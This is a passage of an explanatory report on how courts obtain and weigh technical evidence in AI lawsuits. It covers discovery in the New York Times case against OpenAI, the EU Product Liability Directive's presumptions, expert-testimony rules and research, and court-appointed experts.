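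On 4 September, while the sanctions motion was still pending, both sides asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that the publishers held back their claims against OpenAI about ChatGPT's outputs until the court decides on sanctions. As of 2 November, the court had not ruled on summary judgment (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

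Courts have also refused requests. In January 2026 Wang largely rejected a series of requests for more discovery, according to Law360's *Authors Guild et al v. OpenAI Inc. et al*. In February a district judge set aside an order that would have required OpenAI to give authors its in-house lawyers' messages about deleted training datasets, according to Konnath's *OpenAI Can Keep Atty Comms Secret After All, Judge Says* (2026). Evidence is harder to get from companies outside a lawsuit. In September a magistrate judge refused to make OpenAI and Anthropic supply evidence for three cases against Meta, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge denies bid by authors and publishers suing Meta* (2026).

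### An expert's own prompts

Experts increasingly use AI to get through large document productions, so the opposing side may want to know what they asked the AI. The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group suing Shell in Connecticut, hired the historian Naomi Oreskes to write about the history of climate science. Oreskes and a research assistant used a commercial AI tool to find potentially relevant documents among those the defendants had produced. On 18 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered the foundation to hand over the prompts.

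Farrish reasoned that the filtering was part of the expert's method, and that the other side is entitled to examine an expert's method. The parties had agreed to protect experts' notes, drafts and communications, but Farrish found that the agreement didn't clearly cover prompts. The law firm Mayer Brown thinks this is the first federal decision of its kind (*Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts*, 2026).

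This reverses the roles in the problem of who runs the search. Shell already has the documents and can look for ones the tool overlooked, but the prompts could show whether the selection was slanted from the start. The prompts alone may not be enough to repeat the search, since an AI tool can give different answers to the same prompt, especially after its maker updates it. A proper check would also need the tool's outputs and the model version.

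The foundation objected on 2 June, arguing that Farrish had used a broad relevance test instead of the narrower rules for expert disclosure, and that Shell had never made a formal request. The district judge suspended the order until the court rules on the objection, which was still pending on 10 June 2026. Mayer Brown warns that similar orders could lead to demands for long prompt histories that nobody kept.

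OpenAI has asked the Times for the same kind of evidence. The newspaper's complaint includes an exhibit in which ChatGPT copies its articles, and in March 2026 OpenAI sought the prompts behind it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). An exhibit like this can establish that copying is possible. Whether it is also evidence about ordinary use depends on how hard the Times had to work to get ChatGPT to copy the articles, which only the prompts can show.

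### Who can afford to read it all?

OpenAI says it spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on its productions. The publishers count at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings over their discovery complaints. Large newspapers can pay for this litigation and for experts who can run 250 million prompts. An injured user usually can't, unless a law firm advances the money in return for a share of any award. Such a user may be able to get the logs but not an analysis of them.

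The evidence that discovery improves accuracy is indirect. The usual argument is that a judge with more of the relevant facts will make fewer mistakes. In the experiment by Block and his colleagues, the experimenters supplied the clue that helped Mr. Right, so nobody had to find it among millions of chat logs. A direct test would compare judges' accuracy with and without the documents that discovery produces.

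The Times litigation shows that discovery can correct the record, though it isn't such a test. The publishers' experts could check OpenAI's regurgitation rate, and a second deposition cast doubt on the company's earlier statements. Disclosure also exposed a weakness on the plaintiffs' side. OpenAI says the plaintiffs withdrew a key study after it pointed out that their lawyers had funded the study without saying so. It is still an assumption that a judge or jury given a better record will understand it well enough to make a better decision.

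### Moving the burden of proof

A law can instead reduce how much the weaker side has to prove. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, does this for people harmed by defective products. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and it covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. A newspaper couldn't use it for a copyright claim, but a European family in the Raines' position might be able to sue under it.

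Under Article 9, a claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. A defendant can obtain evidence from the claimant in a similar way. The court can also make a party present its evidence in an easily understandable form, if the cost is proportionate. This could help a judge who would otherwise receive raw logs, although a developer who simplifies the evidence also decides what to leave out.

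Article 10 keeps the ordinary rule that the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but it adds several presumptions in the claimant's favour. The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence that Article 9 requires, if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.

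Another presumption applies when the claimant has the evidence but still can't prove the point. The court must presume that the product was defective, that the defect caused the damage, or both, if the claimant shows that this is likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving it, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

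The rule on withheld evidence makes courts draw the sceptical inference that many people in Jin and colleagues' experiment did not. But a developer can only disclose evidence it has, so one that never tested its chatbot on long conversations has no bad result to withhold. The complexity presumption partly closes this gap, because a developer without test results will struggle to rebut that presumption.

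The directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, although a substantial software update can count as a new release. Member states have until the same date to write the directive into national law, and Germany's justice ministry published a draft in September 2025. If a state is late, a claimant there generally can't invoke the directive directly against a private company. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but that may not be enough to create a presumption.

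### When the presumption is wrong

The main objection to presuming a defect is that it makes some companies pay for harm that no defect caused. Suppose 100 claims depend on evidence that neither side can use to prove its case. If 60 of the products were defective, a court that always rules against the claimant makes 60 mistakes, while one that presumes a defect makes 40. If only 30 were defective, the presumption raises the number of mistakes from 30 to 70, and in all 70 the court wrongly holds a company liable.

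On this count, the complexity presumption improves accuracy only if most of the claims that benefit from it are sound. Requiring claimants to show that a defect is likely should help ensure this. But the court must judge that likelihood from the same evidence that was too complex to prove the claim, so the gap in understanding remains.

The right to rebut the presumption may also help developers less than it appears to, because engineers often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer. A developer with a safe product may therefore be unable to prove that the product wasn't at fault. Defenders of the presumption can reply that the developer is still better placed than the injured person to produce evidence, because it can keep logs and run tests before anyone gets hurt. They may also think it worse to leave an injured person uncompensated than to make a company pay wrongly, which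 is a reason to prefer one kind of mistake to the other but doesn't make the court's findings more accurate.

The presumption for withheld evidence is easier to defend, because a company with a good test result can avoid it by producing the result. The presumption is more likely to be wrong when the order is vague or the company can't find the data. Judging by the months of argument over which logs OpenAI could search, courts will often have trouble telling whether a company is unable to comply or refusing to.

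## Do opposing experts and cross-examination expose weak technical evidence?

Discovery can put a developer's test results in front of a court, but someone still has to notice if the tests were badly designed. For that, American courts rely on a judge who screens expert testimony before the jury hears it, cross-examination by the other side's lawyer, and an opposing expert. Samuel Gross and Kent Syverud reported in 1991 that 86 percent of 529 civil trials involved expert testimony, and that experts from the same general field often opposed each other.

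### What the judge screens for

Judges screen expert evidence under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. Before it, many judges admitted scientific evidence if the relevant scientists generally accepted it. The Court told judges to assess reliability themselves. It suggested asking whether some observation could show the theory to be wrong, whether other scientists have reviewed the research, how often the method errs, and whether the field accepts it. If bad science got through, the Court expected cross-examination, contrary evidence and instructions on the burden of proof to limit the damage. Later decisions extended the screen to all expert testimony, as the psychologist Margaret Kovera explains in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. It therefore covers an engineer's opinion about a chatbot.

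Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now requires expert testimony to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. Since a 2023 amendment, the rule has stated that the party offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the change came about because many courts had treated the requirements as questions of how much weight to give the testimony rather than whether to admit it.

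### When the witness is a machine

Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on an AI tool, but it may not cover a witness who ran the tool without knowing how it works. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin says no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit (abstract in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). A lawyer also cannot cross-examine the tool.

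Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying Rule 702's requirements to AI output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The rule might matter for the self-harm scores in the Raine case, because language models graded the chatbot's answers. Rule 702 would apply if OpenAI offered the scores through an expert, but a court might need Rule 707 if OpenAI offered them through an employee who had only run the test.

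The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published the proposal in August 2025. It then held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Commenters disagreed about whether AI output should ever be admissible without an expert to vouch for it. Some argued that unbiased validation tests could establish reliability just as well, which would let a judge rely on the system's track record without understanding how it works.

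In May 2026 the committee revised the draft instead of advancing it. The new version refers to "artificial intelligence", requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. In June the committee's parent body took no action and sent the rule back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Before that, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already said no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee met again in Boston on 15 October and opened with a panel on deepfakes, according to Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026). The rule may never take effect, since Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports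 that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI project.

### Do judges and lawyers notice the flaws?

Extending the screen to AI helps only if judges can apply it. In a survey published in 2001, Sophia Gatowski and colleagues asked 400 state trial judges about the *Daubert* criteria. Most judges supported their role as gatekeepers and understood peer review and general acceptance. Only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and about as few understood error rates. The survey probably understates how well judges handle these criteria in actual cases, where briefs from both sides may help them. But error rates are central to almost any dispute about an AI classifier.

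Kovera and Bradley McAuliff tested judges' decisions more directly in 2000. Florida judges read about a sexual harassment case in which a psychologist planned to testify about an experiment on how sexually suggestive material affects men's behaviour towards women at work. Some judges read about a valid experiment, and others read about one that had no control group, contained a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result), or let the experimenter's expectations influence the outcome. The quality of the research made no difference to whether judges would admit it. In 2019, Jacqueline Chorn and Kovera varied the reliability of an intelligence test, and judges were again about as likely to admit the unreliable version as the reliable one.

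Lawyers did no better with the harassment materials. In a study by Kovera, Melissa Russano and McAuliff, 95 percent of lawyers said they would ask the judge to exclude the testimony, whatever the quality of the research, so their requests would give a judge almost no help in telling good research from bad. When planning their cross-examinations, the lawyers rarely mentioned the flaws in the experiment's design, and they questioned the design of the valid study as often as that of the flawed ones.

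These lawyers were doing their job, since a lawyer wants to discredit the other side's expert whether or not the expert is right. Fluet and Lanzi's model of cross-examination similarly predicts that a lawyer will choose questions that an honest witness will often fail too. The questions in the model still provide some information, but a lawyer who can't recognise a flaw may ask questions that provide none.

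### What cross-examination can teach a jury

Experiments on cross-examination mostly use mock jurors, who read or watch a simulated trial and give a verdict. Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert (1999) varied the construct validity of an expert's research, meaning whether it measured what it was supposed to measure. Research with poor construct validity influenced jurors' verdicts as much as research with good construct validity, and cross-examination didn't make jurors more sensitive to the difference. Chorn and Kovera found that cross-examination didn't help jurors with an unreliable psychological test either.

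Cross-examination was more effective in a 2015 experiment by Jacqueline Austin and Kovera, where scientifically informed questioning helped jurors recognise that a study had no control group.

A likely reason for the difference is how much a juror has to learn to see the problem. Once a lawyer asks what the researchers compared their subjects with, a juror can easily verify that there was no control group. Poor construct validity is hard to verify even after somebody points it out, because to see that a test measures the wrong thing, the juror needs some idea of what the right measurement would look like.

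Disputes about AI involve both kinds of flaw. A lawyer could probably show a jury that a company never tested its chatbot on long conversations. It would be harder to explain that a self-harm score measures whether another model rated the output acceptable, which may not match whether the output was safe for a suicidal teenager.

### Adding an opposing expert

An opposing expert should be better than a lawyer at exposing weak technical evidence, and is better at identifying its flaws. Kovera reports in *Expert Evidence* that when researchers asked experts to testify against flawed research, the experts identified the flaws. In 2008, Lora Levett and Kovera tested whether opposing experts help jurors.

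Researchers gave people from the community a written transcript of a criminal trial in which an expert testified for the defence. The transcripts varied in whether the expert's research was sound or flawed, and in whether the prosecution had no expert, one who gave standard opposing testimony, or one who specifically addressed the defence expert's methods. If opposing experts worked as a safeguard, the last kind would have made jurors discount the flawed research but still mostly trust the sound research.

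The opposing expert didn't help jurors tell sound research from flawed research. Jurors returned more guilty verdicts whenever an opposing expert testified, regardless of whether the defence expert's research was sound and whether the opponent had discussed its methods. They had become sceptical of both experts. Further work by Levett and Kovera traced this to two rules of thumb that jurors can apply without listening to the testimony: that experts say what they are paid to say, and that disagreement between experts means the field lacks a consensus.

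Researchers use "scepticism" for a general loss of trust and "sensitisation" for an improved ability to tell good evidence from bad. To see why only sensitisation reliably improves accuracy, suppose 100 trials feature a defence expert, and the research is sound in 50 and flawed in the other 50. A jury is right if it relies on sound research or disregards flawed research.

| | Juries relying on sound research | Juries relying on flawed research | Juries that are right |
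|---|---|---|---|
| No opposing expert | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
| Opponent causes scepticism | 20 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
| Opponent causes sensitisation | 35 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 65 of 100 |

Scepticism prevents 15 mistakes about flawed research but causes 15 about sound research. If 80 of the 100 experts had flawed research, scepticism would raise the number of correct juries from 38 to 56. If 80 had sound research, it would lower the number from 62 to 44. Whether scepticism helps therefore depends on how much bad testimony the judge admits.

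The effect of opposing experts also depends on which side has the burden of proof. In Levett and Kovera's trial, the defence lost the benefit of its expert. In a civil suit against an AI developer, the injured user usually needs an expert to prove that the product was defective, so jurors who distrust both experts will tend to find for the developer. A developer could then cancel out a sound expert's testimony by hiring a weak expert who disagreed confidently enough.

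Research on eyewitness testimony, which Steven Penrod and Brian Cutler reviewed in 1989, is more encouraging. Opposing experts made jurors more sceptical, but also more sensitive to the conditions in which the witness had seen the crime. Those experts taught jurors to evaluate somebody else's evidence, which may be easier than getting them to evaluate an expert's own research.

Angela Jones and Kovera found in 2015 that jurors did become sensitive to the quality of the research when the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to explain each flaw and show how it undermined the other expert's conclusion. Other changes have helped less. Levett (2005), in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, found the same general scepticism in a simulated murder trial. Levett also tried to correct for the effects of jurors' attitudes and how the experts presented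 their credentials, but the results were inconclusive.

### Do mock trials underestimate real ones?

Defenders of the jury can object that a written transcript leaves out much of what makes trials work. Real jurors watch witnesses under questioning for hours or days and then discuss the evidence. A juror with a background in statistics might explain a flaw that the others missed. Real jurors also know that their verdict will affect somebody's life, so they may try harder.

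In a study published in 2011, Valerie Hans and colleagues showed a videotaped trial involving mitochondrial DNA evidence to 480 members of a Delaware jury pool, who deliberated in groups of eight. The jurors understood the evidence moderately well, although some got definitions wrong or drew the wrong inferences. This is good evidence that ordinary people can follow technical testimony. But the study didn't compare sound testimony with flawed testimony, so it can't show whether deliberation would have helped jurors tell them apart.

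Studies of real trials have the opposite problem, because nobody knows the correct verdicts. Shari Diamond and colleagues recorded the deliberations of 50 civil juries in Arizona and found that jurors discussed the substance of expert testimony in some depth, but could not check whether they decided correctly. Comparing court records of cases with and without a given kind of expert doesn't solve this, because, as The Jury Expert points out, those cases differ in many other ways that could affect the outcome.

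The objection that mock trials are too crude is weaker than it looks, because they did detect sensitisation after both the informed cross-examination and the visual demonstration. It also applies less to the findings on judges and lawyers, who do decide from written materials whether to admit an expert or try to exclude one. Deliberation may still keep some juries from the scepticism that Levett and Kovera found. Testing this would take an experiment that varies the quality of the research presented to deliberating juries.

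### Experts who don't know who is asking

Courts could try to make experts less biased instead of teaching jurors to see through the bias. The law professor Christopher Robertson proposed blind expertise, in which an intermediary chooses an expert and pays for an opinion without revealing which side asked for it. The party that asked can then present the opinion in court.

There is good evidence of the bias this is meant to remove. In a study published in 2013, Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders, and misled them about who had hired them. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence.

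In 2012 Robertson and David Yokum tested how jurors respond to blinded experts. A national sample of 275 mock jurors watched a video of a staged medical malpractice trial with an expert on each side. The researchers had written the case so that the doctor was negligent, but with two ordinary experts only 46 percent of jurors found negligence. Presenting a blinded expert roughly doubled either side's odds of winning the verdict.

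Blinding made experts more persuasive, but it didn't always make jurors more accurate. Doubling the odds of a negligence finding would raise the share of jurors who found negligence from 46 percent to about 63 percent, and halving the odds would lower it to about 30 percent. Jurors got closer to the truth when the blinded expert testified for the patient and further from it when the expert testified for the doctor. With these figures, blinding would improve accuracy on average if blinded experts took the correct side at least about half the time.

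A company could still undermine blinding by choosing which expert opinion to present. If only 30 percent of qualified experts would support its position, a company that secretly asked five blinded experts would have an 83 percent chance of finding at least one supporter. Jurors would then give extra credit to an opinion chosen for its conclusion. They would need to know how many opinions the company had requested.

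*The Potential of Blind Collaborative Justice* (Wong, Aharoni and colleagues, 2015), a study for the research organisation RAND funded by the US National Institute of Justice, tested whether blinding makes the experts themselves more accurate. The researchers recruited 580 people through scientific societies, and more than half had served as expert witnesses. Each read about facial recognition software that had placed a defendant in a stairwell during a theft. About 10 percent of the people in the building had used the stairwell. The software correctly identified 99 percent of those who had, and wrongly identified 11 percent of those who hadn't. Participants estimated the probability that the defendant had been there.

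A flagged person has a 50 percent chance of having used the stairwell. Of the 1,000 people in the building, 100 used it, and the software flags 99 of them. It also flags 99 of the 900 who didn't. Among the participants who answered without help, 88 percent got this wrong. Many said 85 percent or more, apparently ignoring how few people had used the stairwell.

Some participants thought they were working for the prosecution, some for the defence, and some didn't know. About half also learned beforehand that a panel of 12 scientists had unanimously answered 50 percent. The table shows participants' average error, meaning how many percentage points their answers were from 50.

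| Who the expert was working for | Without the panel's answer | With the panel's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | 32.6 | 28.3 |
| Unknown to the expert | 33.6 | 28.9 |
| Prosecution | 34.8 | 33.3 |

Blinding gave no clear advantage. The blinded experts were slightly more accurate than the prosecution's and slightly less accurate than the defence's, and both differences could easily be due to chance. This is weak evidence against blinding in real cases, because a line of text naming the client influences an expert much less than a fee and weeks of work with a lawyer would. Murrie and colleagues used real payments and found substantial bias.

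The study also shows a limit to blinding. These participants were mostly wrong because they couldn't do the calculation, and hiding the client's identity doesn't fix that. Those who had worked as expert witnesses were less accurate on average than those who hadn't. Participants with advanced science degrees were more confident than the others but no more accurate.

The panel's answer reduced errors surprisingly little, given that anyone who copied it would have been exactly right. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement might come from social pressure rather than understanding. They never gave participants a mistaken consensus, so the experiment can't distinguish experts who recognised a good argument from those who deferred to the panel.

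### Experts who testify together

Courts in Australia and Canada have used concurrent evidence, also called hot-tubbing, in which the parties' own experts testify together. Before trial, the experts meet without the lawyers and write a joint report on where they agree and disagree. At trial, they testify about the remaining disagreements and question each other, and then the judge and the lawyers question them.

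This could address some of the failures of cross-examination seen in the experiments. An expert is more likely than a lawyer to know which question exposes a flaw, and to notice when a witness avoids answering it. The joint report may also narrow what the judge has to decide. For example, two experts might agree that a safety test used only short conversations, and disagree only about how much worse the chatbot performs in long ones. Stating the agreed points separately could also keep jurors from concluding that the experts disagree about everything.

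Researchers have mostly measured satisfaction with concurrent evidence, in which opposing experts testify together. Evaluations in Australia and England have largely asked judges, lawyers and experts for their views, which have generally been favourable. But a judge may like the procedure because it saves time or makes the dispute easier to follow, even if it doesn't change the judge's decisions. Kovera describes three studies on whether concurrent evidence makes clinical psychologists less partisan, improves jurors' decisions and changes which experts lawyers hire, but the laboratory was still analysing the data. The closest test of accuracy would be to repeat Levett and Kovera's experiment with the two experts testifying together and check whether jurors then discounted the flawed research more than the sound research.

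If both experts trust the same flawed benchmark, their joint report will list it as a point of agreement, and nobody in court will have a reason to question it. Meeting privately also doesn't give the user's expert access to internal tests that only the developer's expert has seen, so a court would have to order the developer to share them beforehand.

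## Do experts chosen by the court lead to better decisions?

A judge who distrusts both sides' experts can appoint a neutral one, who has no client to please and can look into whatever the judge finds confusing. Learned Hand proposed a similar arrangement in 1901, in which experts called by neither side would advise juries. American federal judges have been able to appoint such experts for decades but seldom do, so the evidence on whether they help comes from one old survey and a few well-known cases.

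### Witness, adviser, master or committee

Federal courts bring in outside expertise in four main ways. The important difference is how much the parties can challenge what the expert tells the judge.

Under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge can appoint an expert to testify. The judge may ask the parties for names but can choose anyone willing to serve. The expert must tell the parties of any findings, and any party can question the expert under oath before trial and cross-examine them at trial. In most civil cases the parties pay the expert, in shares that the judge sets. The parties can still call their own experts, and the judge decides whether to tell the jury that the court appointed its expert.

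A technical adviser explains the subject to the judge but gives no evidence, so the parties usually can't question the adviser. In *Reilly v. United States* (1988), a federal appeals court approved a trial judge's use of an economist to help calculate damages for a child injured at birth. The court held that the safeguards in Rule 706 didn't apply because the economist wasn't a witness.

A special master, appointed under Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, does part of the judge's work, such as going through a company's accounts and recommending findings. The parties can object, and the judge normally decides the disputed points afresh. But there are limits to what a judge can delegate. In 1997 the judge in an antitrust case against Microsoft appointed the law professor Lawrence Lessig as special master to propose findings on the central dispute. An appeals court ended the appointment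 the next year because the case's complexity didn't justify giving its main question to someone else.

A court can also create a standing committee to check over several years whether a company obeys a judgment. The Technical Committee in the government's search case against Google is the main current example.

| | Who chooses | Who pays | Who can question them | What they can decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
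| Rule 706 expert | The judge, sometimes from the parties' suggestions | Usually the parties | Any party, before and during trial | Nothing |
| Technical adviser | The judge | The parties or the court | Usually only the judge | Nothing |
| Special master | The judge, after hearing the parties | The parties, or a fund in dispute | The parties can object to the master's report | Some procedural matters, but only recommendations on the facts |
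| Google's Technical Committee | Both sides nominate three members, who pick two more | Google | Google can object to recommendations but can't make members testify | Mostly recommendations to the plaintiffs and the judge |

If the judge in the Raine case didn't understand what GPT-4o's 73.5 percent self-harm score measured, an adviser could explain it in ten minutes in the judge's office. But if the explanation was wrong, neither OpenAI nor the family would know the judge had accepted it. A Rule 706 expert would take longer and cost more, but both sides could hear the explanation and object to it.

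### Who appoints experts, and when

Cecil and Willging (1993), in *Court-Appointed Experts*, tried to find out why judges use Rule 706 so rarely. They worked for the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, and sent a one-page questionnaire to all 537 active federal trial judges. Of the 431 who replied, only 86 had ever appointed an expert under the rule. Those 86 had made about 225 appointments, and just over half of them had made only one. One judge had made more than 20, routinely appointing experts in asbestos cases where the two sides' doctors flatly disagreed.

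Of the 385 judges who answered the question, 87 percent thought court-appointed experts were likely to be helpful in at least some types of case. Even among judges who had never appointed one, 67 percent agreed.

Cecil and Willging then interviewed 68 of the judges who had used the rule. The judges had most often appointed doctors (24 cases), engineers (15) and accountants (12). One judge who had needed help with a dispute about software recalled being "in almost total ignorance".

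In 27 of the 45 cases described by judges who had appointed an expert only once, both sides already had experts, who often contradicted each other on nearly everything. In 13 others, at least one side offered no expert testimony, usually because it couldn't afford any. One of the judges interviewed heard a case about a contaminated water supply where the family's lawyer hadn't hired an expert to show that the children were injured. The judge could have ruled for the defendant for that reason, but appointed an expert because children were involved. Someone who sues an AI developer and can't afford an expert might need the same help.

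The most persuasive example in the study is about a planned school for children with disabilities, which opponents said would stand on an earthquake fault. Distinguished experts testified on each side. The judge could have ruled that the opponents hadn't proved their case, but thought this unfair, because the defendants had refused to allow the tests that might have proved it. After the trial the judge reopened the case and appointed an expert, who recommended specific tests. The judge ordered the tests, which ruled out the danger, and let construction go ahead.

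The neutral expert in that case knew which test would settle the question about the fault, and the court had the power to order it, so the judge didn't have to take the expert's word. An expert in a case about a chatbot could likewise name a test on long conversations that the developer had never run.

### Why judges so rarely ask

Cecil and Willging asked 81 judges why courts so rarely appointed experts. Fifty said that an appointment was an extraordinary step for unusual cases, and 39 cited respect for the adversarial system. Fewer mentioned trouble finding or paying an expert, noticing the need too late, or not knowing the procedure. Payment was a particular obstacle when one party was poor, since the other might have to cover the whole bill. In 20 of the 45 single-appointment cases, the judge appointed the expert when a trial or hearing was about to start or had already begun.

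Of 38 judges who had appointed one expert, 29 said their most recent trial included scientific or technical evidence. The judges thought the parties' own experts rarely failed to give them a sound basis for deciding. But in experiments by Kovera and her colleagues, judges were about as willing to admit flawed research as sound research. A judge who doesn't notice a flaw has no reason to think the parties' experts have failed.

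So judges probably appoint experts when the parties' witnesses disagree loudly, and not when both sides trust the same flawed benchmark.

The number of appointments understates the rule's effect, because some judges use the rule as a threat. About a third of the judges who had appointed one expert said they had threatened an appointment to encourage a settlement. One judge who had never appointed an expert said that just raising the subject led lawyers to settle or "tone down the position of their expert". Toning down both sides may improve the evidence if both experts were exaggerating, but if one was exaggerating and the other was right, it makes the accurate testimony less accurate.

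The figures are also old. Cecil and Willging sent out their questionnaire around January 1988, five years before *Daubert* made judges responsible for screening expert testimony. Judges today have more reason to want help, so the share who have appointed an expert could be quite different.

### Fifty-one out of fifty-eight

Cecil and Willging also asked what happened after the appointed expert gave an opinion. Of 58 answers about outcomes, 51 described a result consistent with the expert's advice, 2 described one that wasn't, and 5 fit neither description. Supporters of court-appointed experts can cite this as evidence that the experts are useful, and critics as evidence that they take over the case.

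A high rate of agreement between judges and neutral experts is good evidence that the experts influence decisions, but almost no evidence that the decisions are accurate. Two court systems could get the same score in a survey of agreement, each following the neutral expert in 51 of 58 yes-or-no disputes, and still differ greatly in accuracy. If the experts in one system are right 51 times and the judges catch all seven mistakes, every decision is correct. If the experts in the other are right only 30 times and the judges depart from their advice at random, the judges will get about 30 cases right, hardly better than tossing a coin.

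A court that always defers to its expert is only as accurate as that expert. That may still be a big improvement, but it depends on the judge choosing a good expert, and the judge may be no better at choosing one than at judging the dispute.

Robertson and Yokum's experiment comes closest to testing accuracy. In it, blinded experts swayed jurors even when the experts supported the wrong side. Jurors may well respond similarly to an expert introduced as the court's own.

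### The breast implant panel

The best-known use of Rule 706 began in 1996 in federal lawsuits over silicone breast implants. Thousands of women said that silicone had caused diseases of the immune system and connective tissue, such as lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. Judge Sam Pointer in Alabama oversaw the combined proceedings, known as MDL 926. MDL stands for multidistrict litigation, in which one judge handles the pretrial stages of similar cases from around the country.

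A San Francisco jury had already awarded one woman more than $7 million in 1991, and Dow Corning, a leading manufacturer, had filed for bankruptcy in 1995. Pointer appointed a panel of four scientists, one each from epidemiology, immunology, rheumatology and toxicology. They reviewed the published research and reported in late 1998, after about two years of work that cost the public roughly $800,000. They found that the evidence didn't show that implants caused these diseases. Lawyers for both sides then questioned them on video so that trial courts elsewhere could use the testimony.

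This is better evidence of accuracy than the survey, because other scientists examined the same question. In 1999 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, an American scientific advisory body, reached much the same conclusion. In Oregon, Judge Robert Jones used technical advisers instead of a Rule 706 panel, and in 1996 he decided to exclude testimony that implants caused such diseases. All three groups relied heavily on the same published studies, so by Goldman's reasoning their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be. It is still some evidence, since each group could have found a flaw that the others missed.

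Two years and $800,000 are reasonable for a panel that examines a question shared by thousands of lawsuits. Split across 8,000 claims, the panel costs $100 per claim, but it would be too expensive for one family's lawsuit. Claims against AI companies could also share a panel when they raise a common question, such as whether a model's safeguards weaken in long conversations.

A panel also answers only the question the court gives it, using the evidence available at the time. In 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration warned of a possible link between breast implants and a rare lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. The panel had studied other diseases, so the warning didn't contradict its 1998 report. But the panel no longer existed, so it couldn't correct any company or court that had taken the report as a finding that implants were safe.

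### Objections to a neutral expert

Court-appointed experts can have interests of their own. After the implant panel reported, the plaintiffs' lawyers complained that its rheumatologist had financial dealings with one of the manufacturers while he served on the panel. Pointer refused to disqualify him. Bias can also come from an expert's friendships or earlier research. Judges told Cecil and Willging that they had little difficulty finding experts, largely because they used personal and professional contacts, who aren't a random sample of a field.

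Defenders of Rule 706 reply that the parties can question the expert about all of this and call witnesses who disagree. That is an advantage over a private adviser. But cross-examination did little to help mock jurors recognise unreliable research, and a label such as "appointed by the court" may make jurors less suspicious. Publishing the expert's funding and past positions before the appointment would give the parties something specific to object to.

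A judge may also mistake one school of thought in a divided field for the whole field. Suppose 60 percent of qualified experts hold one view and 40 percent another. A judge who appoints one expert at random has a 40 percent chance of hearing the minority view presented as the neutral one. With three experts and a majority vote, the minority view still wins 35 percent of the time, so adding experts reduces the problem only slowly. The implant panel had four members, but only one from each field, so it had no second epidemiologist who might have disagreed with the first.

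A better remedy is for the judge to ask the appointed expert which of the parties' claims most experts would accept and where experts still disagree, rather than who is right. Cecil and Willging point out that such an expert can help in this way even without a scientific consensus. The judge might then learn, for example, that the field is split 60 to 40, which is a more accurate picture than either side's view alone.

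Cecil and Willging found that judges and experts often spoke privately, usually with the parties' consent. This is harder to defend, because a party can't correct a mistake it never hears about. But judges who know nothing about computers may need to ask basic questions, and may hesitate to do so in front of the lawyers. Giving the parties a recording or written summary afterwards would preserve most of the benefit of privacy, although some judges might ask fewer questions if they knew they were being recorded.

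The most serious objection is that the expert ends up deciding the case. The law gives that job to a judge or jury, and the 51 matches out of 58 suggest that it often passes to someone nobody elected or confirmed. A defender can answer that, without the neutral expert, judges seldom reach an independent judgment on the science. They might instead rule against whoever has the burden of proof, or believe the more confident witness. Deferring to a good expert is more accurate than either. The objection still has force where a decision mixes facts with values. An expert can estimate how often a chatbot fails a suicidal user, but a judge or jury has to decide whether the company took reasonable care.

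### A committee to watch Google

All these experts advise on a question, and then their work ends. But a court that orders a company to change its behaviour for years has to find out whether the company is complying, and the company knows far more about that than the court does.

Judge Amit Mehta faced this problem after ruling in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in internet search and search advertising. The *Memorandum Opinion* issued by the US District Court for the District of Columbia on 5 December 2025 explains the final terms. Google must share some information about its search index and users' behaviour with approved rivals, called Qualified Competitors. It must also supply them with search results and text ads, which is called syndication. Companies that make AI chatbots can benefit too, because Mehta wanted to stop Google from extending its dominance into generative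 AI.

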